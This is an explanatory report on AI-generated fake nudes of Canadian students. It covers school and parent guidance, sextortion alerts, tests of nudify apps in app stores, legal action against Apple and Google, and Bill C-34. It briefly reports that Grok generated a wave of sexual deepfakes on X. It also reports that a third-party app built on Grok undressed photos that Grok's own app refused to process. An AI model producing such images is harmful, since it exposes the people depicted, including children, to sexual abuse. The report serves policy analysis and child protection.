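C3P favours restorative practices, which are meant to repair the harm and get the student who caused it to understand it. In the example, the boy might admit to the girl what he did, apologize if she is willing to hear it, and do educational or volunteer work. C3P doesn't think a simple apology is enough. It tells schools to offer a restorative process only when the affected youth consents and is ready.

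One argument for this approach is that teenagers are still learning to control their impulses. The 2017 family guide quotes Dr. Debbie Lindsay explaining that the part of the brain involved in judgment doesn't fully mature until people are in their 20s. The two students may also have to attend the same school for years, and suspending the boy for a week doesn't help the girl find out who has the picture or what he will do when he returns. A child sexual abuse material charge can also affect a young person's life for a long time, which is one reason Karaian objects to charging teenagers with it.

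However, a girl may find it hard to refuse when her principal asks whether she would accept an apology, particularly if her classmates will blame her for what happens to the boy. Because the process is mostly private, other students may see only that a boy made a nude image of a classmate and was back in class on Monday, which won't deter them. Police can also seize his phone and find out whether he has made pictures of anyone else. C3P accepts part of this case. It says that an officer can help convey how serious the incident is and that the affected youth may feel safer with police involved.

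The guide has little on school discipline. C3P rules out suspending the girl depicted but neither recommends nor rules out suspending the boy responsible. This is a significant gap, because the principal may have to decide that afternoon whether he can be in class with her the next day. eSafety advises schools to write disciplinary measures for deepfakes into their policies in advance, and it combines discipline with restorative approaches.

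eSafety also explains that police may choose an educational or restorative response instead of an investigation that could lead to charges. Canadian police have discretion over young people too, as the Winnipeg case showed. Calling them therefore doesn't commit the school to seeking a prosecution, which weakens the case for keeping them out of impulsive incidents. It doesn't remove it, since a girl may dread having to talk to an officer at all.

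Dietzel, Dodge and colleagues (2024), in *Researchers*, describe a review of secondary school curricula and policies across Canada. Very few provinces and territories recognized in their curricula that sexual violence can happen online, but all except Nunavut had anti-bullying provisions in their education laws, often covering electronic bullying. The researchers, who include Suzie Dunn, argue that calling online sexual violence "cyberbullying" can play down the harm and affect what help students get.

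C3P's guide largely avoids that mistake by comparing the sharing of intimate images to other forms of violence. But it also suggests telling parents that such activity is "unfortunately not uncommon among youth". C3P means this as reassurance, though parents who have just learned about a fake nude of their daughter could hear it as an excuse.

The review examined what schools teach and what their rules cover, not how students fared after a restorative meeting or a suspension. C3P's preference for making amends is reasonable, but it rests on professional judgment more than on evidence that girls do better afterwards. The same is true of the argument that suspensions or charges would deter other boys.

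### Advice for parents and lessons for students

In 2024, as reports of deepfakes in schools rose, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection released a resource to help parents talk to their children about them. Cybertip.ca's *Online Harms* suggests that parents first ask what the child already knows about AI, then discuss how a fake can hurt a real person. Parents then ask "what if" questions, such as whom the child would turn to if someone made a sexual picture of them, or what they would do if someone demanded money to keep it private.

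A third question is about a friend who thinks it would be funny for the child to make AI pictures of someone else. This is probably the most useful question for preventing another case like Collège Béliveau. Parents can easily imagine their child as the victim, but some of their children will use the app to make these pictures.

C3P also updated Kids in the Know, its safety program for kindergarten to grade 12. In 2024 it announced free lessons for grades 9 to 12 that cover sexually explicit deepfakes, along with revised lessons for younger students that introduce deepfakes in grade 7. That is a sensible grade to start because most students turn 12 or 13 that year and police can charge young people from the age of 12, so waiting until high school would be too late for some students.

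### Extortion, and what a private account can do

On October 5, 2026, Cybertip.ca issued an alert about deepfakes in sextortion. It warned that offenders, who used to have to trick a teenager into sending a nude, now increasingly make a fake, often from just a profile picture. Many victims panicked and paid. The alert gives no figures, so it doesn't show how quickly the tactic is spreading. The basic method dates back to at least 2021, when Cybertip.ca started to receive reports of offenders who put a young person's face into a nude photo or video and demanded money or gift cards.

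Cybertip.ca tells young people not to give in to demands and to seek help. It also suggests that they consider private accounts and share photos only with friends and people they know in real life. These steps hide most of the photos a stranger could use, and can also hide the friends and relatives he would threaten to contact. But Instagram profile pictures stay visible even on private accounts.

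A private account does much less against a classmate, who is one of the people she knows in real life. He may already follow her, or know a follower who could send him a screenshot. He can also take his own photo at school, as police allege the two boys in Edmonton did. The setting can still help, since the original photos at Collège Béliveau seem to have come from public accounts, and a student without access to a girl's photos would have to look elsewhere.

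Limiting who can see a teenager's profile doesn't stop students from sharing a fake in private chats. *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens* (Desai, 2026) cites a C3P survey that found an estimated nine in ten teenage victims of sexual violence experienced harm through private messaging. The figure isn't specific to deepfakes, but it suggests that profile restrictions don't address much of the danger.

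Parents should be careful how they give this advice. A girl who has heard that a private account will keep her safe may blame herself if a classmate makes a fake from a public photo. Dietzel and colleagues warn that teaching that focuses on risk can make students ashamed when something happens to them. Cybertip.ca asks parents to reassure a child who is being extorted that it isn't her fault. Parents could tell their child this earlier, when they first go through the privacy settings together.

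### Has anyone evaluated the advice?

Kids in the Know's *School Program* describes the lessons as "research & evidence-based" and approved by education ministries, and says thousands of schools use them. Kids in the Know says C3P draws on tipline data, student advisory groups and outside experts to write them, and points to general research finding that safety programs don't make children unnecessarily anxious. It offers testimonials about the effects of its own lessons, including one from a parent who was confident that the materials "make a difference".

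This is evidence that the lessons are widely used and that at least some parents like them, but it doesn't show whether students who take them are less likely to make a fake nude or more likely to report one. C3P cites no results on either point, and its guide for schools cites no trial of the four steps or of the split between impulsive and malicious incidents.

Researchers could run a trial of the lessons by giving the grade 7 lesson to some schools a term before others, then asking students in both groups what they would do if a friend wanted a fake nude of a classmate. Testing the guide would require following real incidents to see how long the pictures kept circulating, whether police later needed deleted files, and whether the girl pictured was still at the school six months later.

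## What the Centre asks of app stores, payment providers, platforms and Parliament

School lessons and policies apply to students who may already have a nudify app on their phones. Child protection groups also want companies to keep the apps away from them. The case for forcing companies to do so has four premises:

1. Nudify tools have little or no legitimate use.
2. A few companies control access to them.
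3. Those companies can cut off that access.
4. They won't do so unless someone compels them.

C3P has made parts of this case itself, and other organizations have made the rest.

### What C3P has asked for

In 2022, analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examined how Apple and Google enforced age ratings in their app stores. Young users could easily get around the restrictions, according to C3P's *Few barriers preventing kids from accessing adult-rated apps*. The stores also promoted apps to children whose accounts showed they were too young for them. The ratings reflected what developers claimed was in their apps. Lianna McDonald objected that "liquor stores are not allowed to look the other way" when a minor tries to buy beer.

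C3P recommended that the app stores explain how they set and monitor age ratings, enforce those ratings, promote only apps that match the user's age, and use the same ratings in both stores. It said companies could do this voluntarily or governments could require it. The study wasn't about nudify apps, and age ratings would only partly address them, because an 18-year-old could still download one and use it on a photo of a 15-year-old.

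In the winter of 2025–26, Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, generated a wave of sexual deepfakes that spread on X, the social media platform he also controlled. Users didn't need a specialized app to make them. On January 12, 2026, C3P and the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund were calling for an online regulator like the one the Liberal government had proposed in 2024, Karadeglija (2026) reported for The Canadian Press. AI Minister Evan Solomon had said the day before that Canada wasn't considering a ban on X.

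Since then, C3P has asked Parliament to criminalize making sexual deepfakes and to pass Bill C-34, an online safety bill. It may also have asked payment companies or search engines to act against nudify apps, but not prominently. Neither its app store recommendations nor its suggested key points for letters to MPs about Bill C-34 mention these companies.

### The "No to Nudify" statement

An international coalition of seven organizations went further on February 10, 2026, when it called for a global ban on nudify tools within two years, according to INHOPE's *Unifying Voices Worldwide* (2026). The coalition includes INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, as well as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

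The coalition wants every country to outlaw developing, distributing, possessing and commercially using nudify tools, and to hold companies and individuals liable for enabling or profiting from them. App stores, web hosts and internet providers would have to block access. It also wants technology companies to help cut off payments.

The Dutch organization Offlimits published a version of the statement, *Unifying Voices Worldwide* (2026), that lists 107 signatories, and C3P isn't one of them. INHOPE invited others to add their names, so C3P may have signed later, and its absence doesn't mean it disagrees. But the demands about payments and a worldwide ban are the coalition's, and there isn't enough evidence here to attribute them to C3P.

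Outlawing possession could criminalize a 14-year-old student who downloaded an app on a dare and hadn't used it on anyone. The coalition asks for "safeguards to avoid criminalizing children and survivors" but doesn't say what they would be. Parliament could apply the new offences only to people who build, sell or promote the tools. A student who made a fake nude of a classmate could still face a charge under section 163.1.

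### Do the tools have a legitimate use?

The coalition says nudifying "serves no good purpose", yet it asks for exemptions for legitimate use. For example, a company may need to test whether its image generator will undress people, and an adult may want such a picture of themselves. Neither is a good reason to offer teenagers a service that accepts a photo of anybody.

The White Hatter distinguishes between services that mainly sell nude pictures made from ordinary photos and general image generators that people misuse. It suggests looking at what the service mostly does, how the company markets it, what safeguards it has and how it responds to reports of abuse. This test is sensible for a website that advertises undressing people in photos, but many apps are harder to classify.

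*Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, an April 2026 report by the US watchdog Tech Transparency Project, gives the example of a chat and photo-editing app that produced a topless picture of a woman from a clothed one. The app's developer said he had "no idea" it could do this, and then tightened the moderation settings. The app used Grok to generate images, although Grok's own app rejected similar requests when the watchdog tested it.

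That app had other uses, but there was little reason for it to offer a way to make fake nude images of strangers. Lawmakers would therefore do better to restrict that function than to ban every app that has ever offered it. A photo editor could stay in the store as long as it did not let users make such images of anyone.

### What the app store tests found

The Tech Transparency Project tested the stores three times in 2026. In January it counted 55 nudify apps in Apple's store and 47 in Google's. For the April test, researchers set up new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone, entered seven search terms and tried the top ten apps for each term. They used AI-generated photos of women who don't exist, and asked the apps to undress the women or put their faces on naked bodies.

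Of the 46 apps that came up in Apple's store, 18 could nudify images, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's. Both stores showed advertisements for such apps, and their autocomplete suggestions led to more of them. The researchers found 31 nudify apps with ratings that made them available to minors.

In October the Tech Transparency Project created two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for a fictitious 13-year-old American boy to see which nudify apps he could get. It turned on parental controls for one account with each company, then entered 14 search terms and tested the first 15 apps that came up for each, according to *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). Every account could download dozens of nudify apps, and the four had access to 135 in total. Both companies also showed the accounts advertisements for such apps.

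The parental controls required a parent's approval for each download, so the researchers presumably gave it. A real parent might approve them too, because the apps were often rated suitable for a 13-year-old. The stores still relied on developers to describe their own apps, a practice C3P had criticized four years earlier.

The watchdog says people have downloaded the 135 apps 5.5 billion times, based on figures from the analytics firm AppMagic. The total almost certainly includes general-purpose image apps, since some of the searches were for ordinary photo and video tools. If an app undressed the woman in the test photo, all its downloads counted, including those by people who only wanted to animate a photo. The same caution applies to the apps' $3.9 billion in revenue. Neither number measures how many people, or how many students, made fake nudes.

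A 13-year-old's account could get dozens of these apps, which is the important result for schools. Apple and Google control their app stores, but they have much less control over nudify websites, which a student can open in a browser. Web hosts, search engines, payment companies and internet providers would all have to help block those websites.

### What Apple and Google do when someone complains

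Apple and Google already prohibit nudify apps. Each removed more than two dozen after the January report. Apple removed 15 and Google removed seven after the April report, but the researchers still found many in October.

Apple told them that some developers add the feature after the company has reviewed the app, "a malicious tactic known as bait-and-switch". Three days after the watchdog asked for comment on the October findings, Apple announced a specific rule against apps that generate non-consensual intimate images. It also tightened its rules on hidden features. Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related search terms. But apps the companies had removed from the stores kept working on the test phones.

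Apple and Google can remove a nudify app once they know about it. Keeping new ones out is harder, but they could do more than they do now. A watchdog found these apps by uploading artificial photos and checking the results. The stores could run the same test on photo apps every few weeks, including apps they approved long ago.

Companies removed apps voluntarily, without a court order, but they repeatedly did so after outsiders had found the apps for them. Similarly, C3P has found that companies don't always remove abuse images promptly after a notice. When companies act voluntarily, the watchdog also has to check whether the apps have returned.

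### The San Francisco letters and payments

On July 17, 2026, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 face-swapping and nudify apps. He gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026).

A US law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and courts have often extended that protection to app stores. Chiu therefore focused on payments. Because Apple and Google handle purchases inside the apps and keep a share, he accuses them in the letters of "knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding the sale" of the images. A 2025 California law expanded liability for those who help others create or distribute sexual deepfakes, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

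Apple removed three of the apps and began to close the developers' accounts. Google said it had already deleted hundreds of apps with nudify features. The legal theory in Chiu's letters relies on California law, and a court would still have to accept it. In 2024 and 2025, Chiu's office also pursued 16 of the most-visited websites for deepfake nudes, and some settled or shut down.

Payment companies could also act against websites that app stores can't reach, because a card company can refuse to process a site's payments wherever the site is hosted. This would hurt businesses that depend on subscriptions, but it wouldn't stop sites that are free or take cryptocurrency.

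### What a student could still use

Blocking nudify apps and websites wouldn't eliminate the technology, because general image tools with weak filters can also produce fake nudes. Some people also download an image model and run it on their own computer, where there is no store, website or payment to block. The coalition wants companies not to release any model that can make nudified deepfakes unless it has "proven protections". That might improve future models, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

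The better reply to this objection is that setting up a model at home takes time and some skill, which nudify apps don't require. A determined student might still do it, but a boy who wants to make his friends laugh at lunch probably wouldn't. Nobody knows how many students would give up, and the app store tests don't measure this.

Foreign websites can also move to new addresses after a government or court blocks them. Canadian internet providers generally can't control the content they carry without approval from the CRTC, the telecommunications regulator, but courts can order blocking in some circumstances. In 2021 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld an order requiring providers to block services linked to copyright infringement.

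C3P also has experience with blocking. Through Cleanfeed Canada, launched in 2006, Cybertip.ca gave participating internet providers a list of foreign web addresses with child sexual abuse material, and the providers voluntarily blocked those addresses. The list is now part of Shield, C3P's tool for companies. Blocking nudify websites would go further, because a site can offer to make illegal images without displaying any. The White Hatter warns that extending the system would require careful legal and constitutional analysis.

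### What Bill C-34 would require

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection called it "an important step" the same day. The bill is Ottawa's third attempt at a law on online harms. A 2021 proposal failed, and Bill C-63 died when Parliament's session ended before the 2025 election, as Geist (2026), a University of Ottawa law professor, recounts in *Everything All At Once*.

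Bill C-34 would require social media companies to reduce users' exposure to seven kinds of harmful content, including sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent. If someone flagged such an image, the company would have 24 hours to assess it and would have to take it down unless it dismissed the flag, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). If the company didn't help, the victim could complain to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, which could order the company to block the image in Canada. The Commission could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

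Fake nudes fall within both categories. The definition of intimate content in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) includes AI images likely to pass for real recordings, as the federal deepfake offence does. The definition for sexual images of children doesn't require the image to look real, so a crude fake of a 15-year-old could also qualify.

This would strengthen C3P's removal requests considerably, because the company would have a deadline and a regulator to answer to.

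C3P's public case for Bill C-34 is mainly about other dangers, such as luring and sextortion. It argues that parents can't supervise everything their children do online and that companies should follow safety rules there as they do offline. C3P's *Canada needs Bill C-34 to help protect children online* also says reports of sexually explicit AI images and videos of children rose 125% from 2023 to 2024 and another 570% the next year. Together, that is about a fifteenfold increase. C3P doesn't give the starting number there, and the reports aren't limited to images made by students.

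### Would the bill reach nudify apps?

Bill C-34 would do much more about the places where fake nudes appear than about the tools that make them. The table shows how the version now before Parliament would probably apply.

| Service | Would the bill apply? | What it would mean for fake nudes |
|---|---|---|
| Social media platform | Yes, if it meets the criteria in regulations | Quick assessment and removal of flagged images |
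| Private messages | No | No duty to act |
| AI chatbot such as Grok | Probably, if it meets the criteria | Measures to reduce the risk that it produces them |
| Dedicated nudify app or website | Only if cabinet designates that type of service | Child-protection features and transparency, not a ban |
| App store | Probably not | No duty to remove nudify apps |
| Search engine | No | No duty to hide nudify sites |

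The duties for chatbots could prevent another episode like the one on X. Operators would have to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that their chatbots give users harmful content, including realistic fake nudes. But the definition of a chatbot covers systems that hold conversations and can simulate a lasting human relationship, so it excludes an app that simply accepts a photo and returns a nude.

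Such an app could instead be an "online service", a broad category for other interactive websites and apps. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by another law firm, Osler, explains that cabinet would first have to find that a category of services poses a significant risk to children. The operator would then have to protect children and be transparent, but wouldn't have to reduce harmful content, as social media and chatbot operators would.

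The bill excludes websites and apps that mainly sell or list goods and services, so it probably excludes app stores. It also excludes those that mainly provide search results. Payment companies don't fit easily into any of the bill's categories.

The bill as written probably wouldn't stop the boy in the earlier example from downloading a nudify app, and it wouldn't apply to the private messages he uses to send the picture to four friends. It could help the girl if one of the friends posted the picture publicly. C3P has good reasons to support the bill, but passing it wouldn't meet the demand to cut off access to the tools.

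### Age checks, privacy and expression

The most controversial part of the bill is a minimum age of 16 for accounts on certain social media services. Services could get an exemption by showing they have adequate safeguards for children. But the ban could take effect before the Commission is ready to grant exemptions, and the government expects setting up the regulator to take 12 to 18 months or more, according to a Conservative MP quoted in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). Adults would have to pass age checks in the meantime.

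According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), platforms could estimate most adults' ages from their past activity, but users who seem close to 16 would have to show identification or scan their faces. The ban could also face a constitutional challenge over freedom of expression. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, told MPs in November that 70% to 85% of Australians under 16 were still on social media despite a similar ban (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). OpenMedia wants MPs to drop the age limits but supports a duty of care for platforms.

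The threat of large fines could lead platforms to delete lawful posts as a precaution. To limit this risk, the bill bars safety measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit expression, and lets affected users ask for reconsideration. OpenMedia wants companies to assess the effects on privacy and expression as well. The risk seems smaller for fake nudes than for hate speech, because the definition is narrower and few people have a legitimate reason to post a realistic nude of someone without their consent.

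As of December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so its position will largely decide which amendments pass. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary proposed delaying the age ban until the Commission can review companies' safety plans. The delay would reduce protection against fake nudes only slightly, because the ban doesn't cover nudify apps. At most, the ban might reduce the number of public photos of younger students.
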